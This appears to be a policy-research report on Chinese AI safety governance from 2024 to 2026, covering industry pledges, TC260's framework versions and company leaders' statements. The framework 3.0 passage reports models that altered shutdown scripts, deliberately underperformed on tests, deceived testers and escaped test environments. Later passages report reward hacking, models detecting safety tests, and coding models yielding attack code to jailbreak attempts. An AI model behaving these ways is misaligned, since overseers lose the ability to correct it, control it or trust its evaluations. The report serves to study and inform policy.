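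The two sides of the dispute over whether companies delivered are partly talking about different promises. AI Frontiers' complaint about unfulfilled promises concerns the Seoul commitments. A company could have reported to CAICT on its safety teams and still have failed to do what it promised in Seoul, so the July reports do not refute the criticism. The criticism also does not show that companies broke the December pledge.

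Companies also differed in how they responded to foreign requests for information. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that Zhipu answered the American non-profit's safety survey in July 2025. DeepSeek did not, and neither did Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

Independent testing would be better evidence than any of these reports. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains to its set of safety tests. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that CAICT has published its results without naming the models, and that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. Outsiders therefore could not use the published results to check whether a particular signatory had kept its word.

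In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed another set of joint commitments organised by the AIIA, this time on the safety of agents, Concordia AI reports. Around the same time, the industry ministry was warning about security flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that was spreading quickly in China. Concordia AI notes that the AIIA had worked on agent safety before OpenClaw became popular, so the pledge was probably not just a reaction to those warnings. The pledge shows that the alliance could bring companies together on a specific technology, though four fewer signed than in December 2024.

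### What a joint pledge reveals about one leader

The December list of signatories names companies but no founders or chief executives, and every company accepted the same text. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the signatures whether a founder worries about losing control of AI or left the invitation to the legal department. China Mobile is state-owned, so declining an initiative backed by the industry ministry would probably have been harder for it than joining.

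The pledge could still have made it easier for individuals to speak about AI risk. An executive who wanted to warn about uncontrollable agents could point to a text signed by sixteen other companies and backed by a ministry think tank. The promise to appoint a leader responsible for safety could also have given someone in each company, though not necessarily the founder, a reason to discuss safety publicly.

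There is little sign that chief executives used this opportunity. Singer and Concordia AI both analyse the December commitments without quoting a signatory's chief executive on them. Both wrote within a few months of the signing and could easily have missed a remark at a small Chinese event. The closest case is Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who spoke at a Beijing conference in June 2024, a month before the plenum, about his company's participation in a different pledge, the Seoul commitments.

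Concordia AI reports that at the same conference, the head of Baichuan compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and the head of Moonshot AI raised the possibility of a model with its own intentions. Both spoke before the plenum endorsed AI safety and before companies had a joint pledge, and their remarks were blunter than anything in the pledge. Neither company was among the first seventeen signatories in December, though either may have joined later, and two companies are a small sample.

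## Did companies take up the AI Safety Governance Framework?

The plenum called for oversight of AI safety without saying which risks it meant. Less than two months later, on 9 September 2024, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) listed 26 risks, from biased algorithms to AI that tries to "seize control from humans". TC260 revised the framework in September 2025 and again in September 2026, and gave loss of control more prominence each time. Executives who wanted to talk about severe dangers could therefore cite an official text. The evidence that they did so is thin, and hard to interpret because some companies helped write the framework.

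### Version 1.0

The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule. It has four broad principles:

- tolerate innovation, but act promptly against threats to national security, the public interest or individual rights;
- keep watching for new risks and adjust quickly;
- combine technical safeguards with good management;
- cooperate with other countries.

TC260 also gives priority to "innovative development", so a company could quote the framework in support of going faster.

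The risks fall into two groups of thirteen. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, and include models that nobody can explain and training data poisoned by attackers. They also include the risk that foreign governments may cut off supplies of chips and software, another example of how much *anquan* can cover. Application risks come from the way people use AI, and include fraud, cyberattacks and "cognitive warfare".

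A table at the end of the document pairs each risk with technical measures and broader policies. One risk is that AI will help non-experts design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Under the paired measures, providers should remove features that people could abuse and should trace what customers use a system for. Under a separate item, developers should keep sensitive material about such weapons out of training data.

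Loss of control is the last of the framework's 26 risks and is listed under "ethical risks". TC260 describes a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. The measure listed for this risk is emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. Such controls might help a power grid operator switch off a faulty system, but they would do little about a model that copied itself out of its developer's laboratory. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, called the framework's treatment of frontier risks substantial, which is a fair description of the list of risks but overstates the remedies.

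TC260 also proposed registering AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, without giving a figure. It said developers should test their models regularly and write detailed reports, but it set no pass mark like those in its tests for chatbots.

### From a future danger to a defect in the model

Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure of the first version and added more detailed risk categories and principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also added a third group of risks, derivative risks, which are AI's wider effects on society. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three groups to version 1.0, which has only two.

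Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. TC260 warned that such models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", but recommended only that developers or others do more to assess how flaws spread from one model to another. It also predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour, after referring vaguely to changing views on employment in the first version.

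In version 2.0, TC260 warned that terrorists could obtain dangerous knowledge about weapons through models that look up documents as they answer. Sheehan and Singer count this among the main changes. But version 1.0 already covered the risk that AI would help non-experts make weapons, and it included the same remedy, excluding sensitive training data, in nearly the same words. So a company that began to discuss weapons in late 2025 may not have been responding to version 2.0.

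The changes on human control were larger. A new appendix on trustworthy AI began with the principle that people must keep the final decision at critical stages. TC260 also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It proposed grading risks by a system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use, and called for an AI safety assessment system. Ten days later, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading scheme into a formal standard.

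TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, warns in its preface that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement and that people may be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of its development. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control. TC260 also commits to studying common criteria for dealing with catastrophic risks.

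The most important change since 2024 may be that TC260 now places uncontrolled behaviour among the inherent risks of models. Version 3.0 lists models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box describes cases from industry reports in which models changed a shutdown script so that they could keep working, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The placement matters because developers are responsible for defects in their models, whereas it is much less clear who should deal with a distant ethical risk.

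| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Last of 26 risks, as a future danger | First principle in an appendix on trustworthy AI | One of five governing principles; deception and disobedience count as model risks |
| Open models | Flaws in a base model spread to models built on it | Criminals can train malicious versions | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
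| Other emphasis | Content, data and cybersecurity | Jobs, weapons knowledge, risk grading | Agents, robots, automated cyberattacks |

A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, compares the rules for agents in version 3.0 to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and as few permissions as possible, needs human approval for risky actions, and loses its credentials when it is taken out of service. The commentary also describes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new products under supervision and, under certain conditions, be exempt from liability. These parts concern products that companies already sell, so companies probably have more reason to follow them than the passages on self-improvement.

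The day after version 3.0's release, reporters asked the foreign ministry about warnings from the American AI industry. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, cited the new framework as evidence of China's efforts, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

### Companies among the authors

The CAC's announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, credits "industry enterprises" with helping to write it. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), a state newspaper article, calls them "leading enterprises". Sheehan and Singer find Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that companies also took part in version 3.0. OhmyNews counts 26 contributors, including research institutes and universities, but does not name them.

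TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a related draft guide to using AI safely, also lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group, Xiaomi, Kuaishou and ByteDance's Volcano Engine among its drafters.

As with the committee's earlier standards, a company that adopts the framework's language may be repeating words it proposed itself, and the acknowledgements do not show who proposed what. For example, Alibaba publishes open models and had an obvious interest in the mild remedy for their risks, but that is not evidence that it wrote the remedy. Companies and officials could also influence each other within a single drafting meeting, since officials choose the participants and decide the final text.

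Employees of at least two large companies worked on an official document that discussed biological weapons and loss of human control, so companies could evidently discuss these risks with regulators. However, this is very different from a founder raising them publicly under his own name.

Drafters also know a framework's contents before the public does. A company could change its practice before the release date and still be responding to the official text, so the usual test of whether a change came before or after a signal works poorly here. A company that had not helped draft the framework but began to use TC260's more unusual ideas, such as the group of derivative risks or the three grading factors, would be more informative evidence. Talk of deception or biological weapons would be much weaker evidence, because researchers abroad use the same terms.

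### Three levels of uptake

A company can take up the framework by citing it, borrowing its categories, or changing how it tests and releases models. Each requires more than the one before, though a company could also change its practice without mentioning TC260.

Citing the framework would take a company almost no effort. Neither Sheehan and Singer nor Geopolitechs gives an example of a company doing so, but both wrote within about a month of version 2.0's release. A company could also cite the framework in a model's technical documentation, or in filings that outsiders never see. The lack of well-known examples is therefore weak evidence that companies ignored it.

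The closest thing to a public endorsement of the Framework is a 2025 article in *Science* that Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek wrote with leading Chinese legal scholars. They defended China's approach to AI regulation as a whole, according to AI Safety in China, and described it as friendly to innovation. They also acknowledged "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems. These statements go well beyond compliance language, and the advice applies to Fu's and Wu's own employers. But it is a joint article in English for an international scientific readership, and neither Fu nor Wu heads his company.

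It is harder to tell whether companies borrowed the framework's risk categories. Alibaba and Tencent published their frontier-safety reports about eight or nine months before version 1.0, so neither can have taken the subject from TC260. Alibaba's safety chapter of April 2025, published seven months after version 1.0, left out catastrophic risks, so the company evidently saw no need to copy the framework's full list. The revised commitments of July 2025 did mention frontier risks, but they came from bodies linked to the industry ministry.

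TC260 influences companies most when it turns the framework into standards. Sheehan and Singer report that it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 in January 2025, and that some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by that October. Companies have to follow these, but labels mainly address confusion and fraud, and the Interim Measures had already required them for generated images and video.

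A company could follow TC260's guide to AI emergencies closely without preparing for most of the severe frontier risks in version 2.0 of the framework. TC260 issued the guide on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0. Under the guide, companies should set up response teams, hold drills and report significant incidents to regulators, but the incidents it covers are harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems. AI Safety in China found brief references in the guide to AI-driven cyberattacks, but none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse.

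CAICT's tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, published on 24 November 2025, suggest that safeguards were still weak. CAICT rated nine models as medium risk and two as high risk. AI Safety in China reports that testers without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that the models refused fewer than 40 percent of more sophisticated attempts to get around their safeguards. TC260 had listed help with cyberattacks as a risk 14 months earlier. The results do not show whether the companies were becoming more careful, and some of the models may have been older than version 2.0 of the framework.

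The clearest change in release practice came from Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu's vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

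Zhipu's delay is what a reader of version 2.0 might hope for, but neither account connects it with TC260. The DeepLearning.AI article places the delay in a debate about whether anyone should publish the weights of such models, and compares it with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments. Any of these could explain the delay as well as the framework does. The effect was also temporary, because after two weeks anyone could download the model and try to remove its safeguards.

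In October 2026, a month after version 3.0 of the framework came out, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot AI's Kimi had limits on cyber offence. A new department takes time to plan, so any influence the framework had on ByteDance probably came through an earlier version or through the drafting.

### A framework with red lines

TC260's grades are meant to help regulators match safeguards to the risks of a particular use of AI, and do not specify when a developer should stop. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that specifies this. It covers only severe risks and has two kinds of threshold. Yellow lines are early warnings that stronger safeguards are needed, while crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment.

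A company that adopted these thresholds would accept the kind of limit that the December 2024 commitments left out. It is unclear whether any commercial developer has done so. In January 2026, CAICT used OpenAI to illustrate limits on frontier risk, which suggests that no large Chinese developer had publicly adopted the thresholds. Concordia AI's newsletter is one of the main sources on what Chinese companies do about safety. Its finding that companies neglect frontier risks fits the other evidence, but Concordia has an interest in the question because it would like companies to adopt thresholds like its own.

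### How CAICT ranked loss of control

Companies that looked to official bodies for guidance on loss of control found differing views. Two months after version 2.0, on the same day as its test results, CAICT published a report on AI safety that ranked risks by potential harm, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control a "medium-low priority" because it considered the potential harm very high but the risk unlikely to materialize in the near term. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in some industries higher, at medium, because they are far more likely, though less harmful.

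The ranking does not strictly contradict the framework. TC260 lists risks without ranking them by urgency, and CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. But CAICT's method gives likelihood heavy weight, so it will tend to rate any danger that has not happened yet as less urgent, however severe. The box in version 3.0 about models that refused to shut down would be a reason to revise the estimate.

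Official texts also differed on weapons. CAICT's report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. AI Safety in China found this surprising because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks. Three days after the report, a government white paper on arms control called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear and biological weapons did not mention AI.

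CAICT's testing had already narrowed. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered whether models showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity", but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), as ChinAI noted. CAICT widened its tests again only in February 2026. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, thought the government had opened AI safety for discussion but had not decided its position.

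This uncertainty makes it easy for a company to defend staying silent. An executive who warned about uncontrollable AI in late 2025 could cite TC260, and one who called the danger remote could cite CAICT. Neither would have contradicted official opinion, so the framework made it safer for executives to speak if they wanted to, but put little pressure on the others.

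## Did DeepSeek's success and Xi's February 2025 symposium free founders to speak?

How safe an executive felt citing TC260's framework in a warning about AI depended partly on how China's leaders were treating private business at the time. In January and February 2025, the country's top leaders twice appeared on television with Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. Within weeks, journalists were reporting new controls on his company.

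### From R1 to the symposium

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang asked for opinions on the government's work. Liang looked strikingly young among the academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates, according to a Reuters report carried in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. The worldwide fall in technology shares that made DeepSeek famous came a week later, so officials had evidently noticed Liang before most foreigners did.

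On 17 February, Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, and Li Qiang also attended. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) calls it the first such high-level symposium since 2018 and a strong signal meant to boost companies' confidence. China Daily (2025) lists six entrepreneurs who spoke: Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Lei Jun of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree, and the chairmen of the carmaker BYD, the agricultural company New Hope and the chip company Will Semiconductor.

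Liang was not one of the six. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* noted that footage showed him in the front row, along with Alibaba founder Jack Ma and Tencent's Pony Ma. Xinhua's short official notice, *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025), names only the politicians.

Xi promised to tackle financing difficulties, late payments and market barriers, according to China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise*. He also told the entrepreneurs that this was a prime time to show what they could do. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, thinks the meeting was meant to encourage investment and to present private companies as leaders in fields such as chips, AI and robotics. AI therefore featured at the symposium as an achievement, and these accounts do not emphasise AI risk. However, the six entrepreneurs' speeches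 are public only in outline, as suggestions for developing the private economy, so one of the six may have raised it.

### The case that founders had more latitude

Jack Ma's presence is the best argument that the symposium made it safer to speak. In October 2020, he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, and days later they suspended Ant Group's listing. Other founders could conclude that one public remark might cost a company billions. When Ma reappeared in front of Xi, they could also conclude that the leadership was willing to forgive. But that was more than four years after his speech, and Ma did not speak at the symposium. The leadership evidently wanted viewers to see him there, though this does not show that it wanted to hear his criticism.

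The second argument rests on the access to policymakers that Singer and Sheehan describe. A founder who worried about dangerous AI could now perhaps tell the premier. But that might also make him less likely to warn the public, because speaking privately to an official could achieve more and carry less risk. Founders could therefore raise more concerns within the system without making more public statements than before.

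### The case that controls tightened

Most of the evidence for tighter control concerns DeepSeek and comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. Three people familiar with the company told The Information, an American technology news site, that DeepSeek's executives had restricted some researchers' travel abroad. Two others said that the government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company has its headquarters, was screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

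Singer and Sheehan repeat these reports and add that the provincial authorities had told headhunters to stop recruiting DeepSeek's staff. They also write that some employees gave up their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it is unclear whether the company or the authorities imposed the travel limits. Several articles repeat the same few sources, so this evidence is easy to overcount.

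Later reports suggest the controls spread. In May 2026, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* relayed a Bloomberg report that other companies were also asking top engineers for their passports. It said the line between company policy and government guidance was blurred in practice. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report from around March 2025 that the authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States.

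These measures protect secrets and talent. None forbids discussing AI risk, though a researcher without a passport can't speak at a conference abroad. Separately, Singer and Sheehan suggest that companies may now hesitate to depart from the Party's unspoken norms on frontier safety.

Singer and Sheehan say only that this "may" happen, and they do not name a company that dropped a safety policy or kept quiet for this reason. Their claim is also about what companies do, so applying it to what founders say requires a further inference. The effect would also depend on the norm. TC260 was giving loss of control more prominence with each version of its framework, so a company anxious to stay in line could talk about that risk more.

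### Liang's interviews and his silence

Liang is a good person to check for signs that the symposium freed founders to speak, since he had recently met both Xi and the premier. Before 2025 he had given only two interviews, both to the Chinese outlet 暗涌Waves. In the first, available in translation as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he explained why a hedge fund wanted to build large language models. The second, from July 2024 and translated by MR Online, begins with the price war that DeepSeek's V2 model had set off. Readers mostly remember the interviews for his views on research and Chinese innovation, and neither is known for a warning about AI.

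After R1, Liang stopped giving interviews. RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), a Reuters report on the website of Hong Kong's public broadcaster, says that by November neither he nor DeepSeek had commented publicly on the company's success. They had also skipped the main Chinese technology conferences.

Liang said less in public after the symposium than before it, the opposite of what one would expect if DeepSeek's success and the symposium had freed founders to speak. But he was avoiding every subject, not just AI risk, and he had always been reclusive. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes him as unusual among China's tech elite, so his silence is also weak evidence about other founders.

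A transcript leaked in July 2026 offered a rare look at what Liang says in private. It covered a meeting of almost four hours with potential investors on 20 May, and it spread on Chinese social media. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, notes that DeepSeek did not confirm that it was authentic. The business site Huxiu warned that software had transcribed and edited the text without separating the speakers, so names and figures could be wrong. However, 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had vouched for the contents. The transcript is probably reliable for Liang's main points but not for his exact words.

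Liang stressed the word "restraint" (克制) most, meaning restraint in making money rather than caution about AI. He said DeepSeek could charge more, but sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months. He also saw releasing models openly as a form of restraint, and expected to do so even with the strongest ones. TC260 had warned eight months earlier that criminals could retrain openly released models.

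Liang also told investors what steps he expected on the way to AGI. After today's agents, he expected models that keep learning after training, then a "singularity" at which a model develops its own successor, and then robots that do housework and look after the elderly. He presented the singularity as a milestone, and the version by 李 and 温 includes no warning in this passage. The singularity is a form of recursive self-improvement, which TC260 said in September 2026 people might be unable to control.

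Founders usually want to sound confident when raising money, so his optimism is unsurprising. But the meeting was private, so he could have spoken more freely there if politics alone had kept him from warning the public. The talk suggests that danger was not a priority for him to discuss. It is weaker evidence about his beliefs, especially since a summary of a 34,000-character transcript could easily leave out a brief remark.

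### What DeepSeek's researchers said

DeepSeek's researchers said more than Liang did. In September 2025, *Nature* published the company's paper on R1, with Liang as corresponding author. The supplement contains a safety report with benchmark results and a description of the filters on DeepSeek's own service. The researchers acknowledged that attackers could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning could make such plans easier to carry out. They also wrote that users could remove a public model's safeguards by training it further. They rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and much better with the filters, which people who download R1 do not get automatically.

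This mostly concerns present harms, with some severe misuse. It is a clear change from the V2 paper of 2024, which reported no safety benchmarks. The supplement also describes reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. DeepSeek treated this as an engineering problem, though the same behaviour in a more capable system is one reason some people worry about loss of control.

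*Nature*'s peer review explains the new safety material better than the symposium does. The January paper had no comparable safety report, and the researchers added detail on safety after reviewers commented. The article came out two days after version 2.0 of TC260's framework, but peer review takes months, so the article was not a reaction to that version either.

On 7 November 2025, the senior researcher Chen Deli spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the government organises. He shared the stage with the chief executives of five other companies from Hangzhou's group of "six little dragons". The moderator asked how open-source models could help AI benefit society. Chen replied that the risks might outweigh the opportunities in the long run, and gave companies a different duty at each stage, according to the English transcript, Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*:

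- For the next three to five years, people and AI will work well together. Companies should be "evangelists" who make the technology cheap and widely available.
- In five to ten years, AI will begin to replace some workers. Companies should be "whistleblowers" who tell the public which jobs and skills will go first.
- In ten to twenty years, AI may replace most jobs and severely disrupt society. Companies should be "guardians of humanity", who at a minimum protect human safety.

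Chen said AI could become smarter than people and a "subject in society", whereas earlier machines had only been tools. He did not think anyone could really slow its development, because some company would always continue, and that company would have to replace human labour to make outsized profits.

Job losses do not fit exactly into any of the four kinds of risk language, though present harms is the closest. The passage about machines smarter than people is close to loss of control, but the danger Chen described comes from AI doing what companies want, not from AI disobeying people or escaping from them.

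Chen's remarks are better evidence of freedom to speak than anything Liang has said, because Chen brought up the danger himself, in front of a Chinese audience at an official event. His subject was fairly safe, since TC260 had predicted a fall in demand for traditional labour less than eight weeks earlier. His conclusion was less safe. While the government was promoting AI across the economy, he said that the mark of success for the AI revolution might be that it replaces the vast majority of human jobs. Geopolitechs' transcript shows no sign that the organisers objected, and the moderator moved on to technical obstacles.

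But Chen, who spoke most bluntly, is an employee and had not been at the symposium. The founders beside him said less about danger. Wang Xingxing, who had spoken in front of Xi in February, said robots lacked good models and data. Feng Ji, the founder of the video game company Game Science, called it a huge risk that a few companies might monopolise the benefits of AI, and then praised DeepSeek for making him more optimistic. Most of these founders run companies that make robots, medical devices or games, so they had less reason than Liang to discuss advanced language models.

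### Models that recognise tests

In June 2026, a more specific concern about DeepSeek's models came from outside the company. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested whether models noticed they were being tested. It used a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on this measure and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional, according to South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

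If a model behaves better when it notices a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. This is a loss-of-control concern, but Neo Research's finding does not count as a statement by DeepSeek. The company does not seem to have published a similar finding about its own models, although a short passage in a technical document could easily have escaped notice. Three months later, TC260 listed models that deceive their testers among the risks in version 3.0, so an official body was more outspoken on this subject than DeepSeek.

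### Latitude to do business and latitude to discuss danger

Xi's promises at the symposium were about money and markets, and DeepSeek later had considerable freedom in both. In 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first round of outside funding, according to the introduction to Sinocism's translation of Liang's talk. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion, and a national AI investment fund 1 billion, about 2 percent of the total. If the transcript is accurate, Liang also felt free to plan the open release of his strongest models despite the dangers TC260 had described, so freedom to do business can include taking risks that officials have warned about.

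Founders may still not be able to discuss those risks freely, and DeepSeek's success may have made it harder for Liang to do so. RTHK reports that Beijing has presented DeepSeek as a symbol of China's technological strength and resilience against American sanctions. If Liang said his models might be dangerous, he would be criticising something the state was proud of, and foreign governments could cite him to justify keeping DeepSeek out of their markets.

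Secrecy could also make it easier for Chinese companies to talk about the distant future than about what their newest systems can do. Chen's forecast for the next twenty years revealed nothing about DeepSeek's work, but a researcher who wanted to describe a dangerous ability in an unreleased model would have to consider whether the description might be a state secret. This is speculation, because no report describes such a case. The *Nature* paper is a partial exception, since it described R1's own weaknesses, but by then the model had been available to download for eight months.

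## What did the leadership say about AI risk in 2025, and did executives repeat it?

On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese vice premier warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about a disorderly race to develop AI. In April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and in July China put forward a global action plan on AI governance. The wording became stronger and the proposed measures more detailed, but none of these texts listed loss of control or weapons as a danger. Alibaba's leaders spoke publicly before and after the Politburo session, but their reported remarks include almost none of Xi's warning.

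### A "gray rhino" at Davos

Ding Xuexiang is one of China's top seven leaders and heads the Party's commission on science and technology. His prepared speech at Davos, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (2025), was mostly about trade and the Chinese economy. In it, he mentioned AI as an opportunity and as a field in which poorer countries were falling further behind. He warned of AI's dangers only afterwards, when answering questions from the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab (China Daily, 2025).

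Ding replied that AI could drive development but might also "turn into a source of risks", according to the official English summary *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025). He said that if countries slid into "disorderly competition", the result would be a "gray rhino", a likely and visible danger that people neglect. He wanted the United Nations to lead on rules, as it had on nuclear safety and biosecurity.

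Ding named the race between countries as the danger. He did not say what it might lead to, and he was confident that China could manage AI at home. Some English versions make the remark sound more dramatic. China Daily wrote of a "Pandora's box" of uncontrollable risks, but the official summary mentions only a Pandora's box, not uncontrollable risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies extreme risks from AI, quotes Ding as warning of "reckless" competition.

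Concordia AI notes that no top official had previously used "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" about the international AI race, and that earlier talk of gray rhinos in finance had coincided with government action. The remark may not signal similar action on AI, because Chinese regulators can discipline Chinese banks but cannot slow down American AI companies. It also fitted Beijing's complaints about American export controls. Chinese officials had already been more explicit abroad. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity had to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI.

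Executives had little reason to repeat the gray-rhino remark, because their own companies were competing in AI. The month after Davos, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called artificial general intelligence the company's "primary objective". Ding also compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver does not dare to accelerate unless the brakes work. That comparison would have suited executives better, because they could quote it in favour of both safety and speed.

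### The Politburo session of 25 April

Leaders concerned with national security were already paying more attention to AI. On 28 February the Politburo held a study session on "constructing a safer China", which placed AI under public security, alongside disasters, workplace accidents, and food and drug safety. On 15 April the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that AI was developing explosively and increasing technological risks. He also accused advanced countries of trying to stop others from catching up, as AI Safety in China reports.

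The Politburo's study session of 25 April was its first on AI since 2018. The official summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has a headline about self-reliance, applications and orderly development. Of the six paragraphs reporting Xi's speech, one is mainly about risk. In the others he called for better chips and basic software, more use of AI in industry, government support, education and international cooperation. In *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), Trivium China took the main message to be that developing AI was a top priority. Four days after the session, Xi visited a Shanghai start-up centre focused on large models.

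Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and to build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. CSIS uses "unprecedented" to translate both 前所未有 ("never existed before"), which describes the opportunities, and 前所未遇 ("never encountered before"), which describes the risks.

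| | Politburo, October 2018 | Politburo, April 2025 | Global action plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the risks | "Potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Space | Two sentences in a paragraph on people's livelihoods | One paragraph | One of 13 points, and clauses in several others |
| Measures | Analyse and prevent risks; study legal, ethical and social issues; improve laws | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response; faster work on laws and standards | Risk assessment, testing, stricter rules for riskier systems, emergency response, tracing of misuse |
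| Aim | AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable" | The same Chinese phrase, now usually translated with "safe" | Safety, reliability, controllability and fairness |
| Who should act | Chinese officials | Chinese officials | Governments, international organisations, companies, researchers and citizens |

The 2018 column uses New America's translation. Xi's language on risk clearly became stronger between the two sessions. The measures were not entirely new, since similar mechanisms had already appeared in ethics guidelines from 2021 and the emergency plan of February 2025.

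### How much did the risk paragraph matter?

Specialists disagreed about this soon after the session. In Webster and Loke's *Forum*, DigiChina's collection of short comments, Scott Singer called the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulation to follow soon. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The summary does not mention large language models, agents or AGI, and the expert who lectured the Politburo, Zheng Nanning, was known for his work in computer vision. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that a full paragraph on safety was unusual in such a high-level text, but concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's approach to AI safety.

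Other contributors paid more attention to the rest of the speech. Kristy Loke thought it showed that China hoped to beat the United States by using AI across the economy, without racing to build AGI. Paul Triolo took the passage on chips as a response to American export controls. He thought the leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat.

Singer and Toner disagree less than they seem to. Singer judged how strongly Xi spoke and whether he proposed specific measures, while Toner asked whether the leaders had engaged with recent technology. The text supports both. Toner's point probably matters more for company leaders, because a warning that doesn't name a danger gives little help to an executive who wants official backing for talking about uncontrollable AI.

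Singer's forecast of regulation is hard to judge. TC260's guide to AI emergencies came out five months later and fits Xi's call for emergency response. But Wagner and Zhou noted that the standards bodies already had detailed work plans before the session, so TC260 might have written the same guide anyway.

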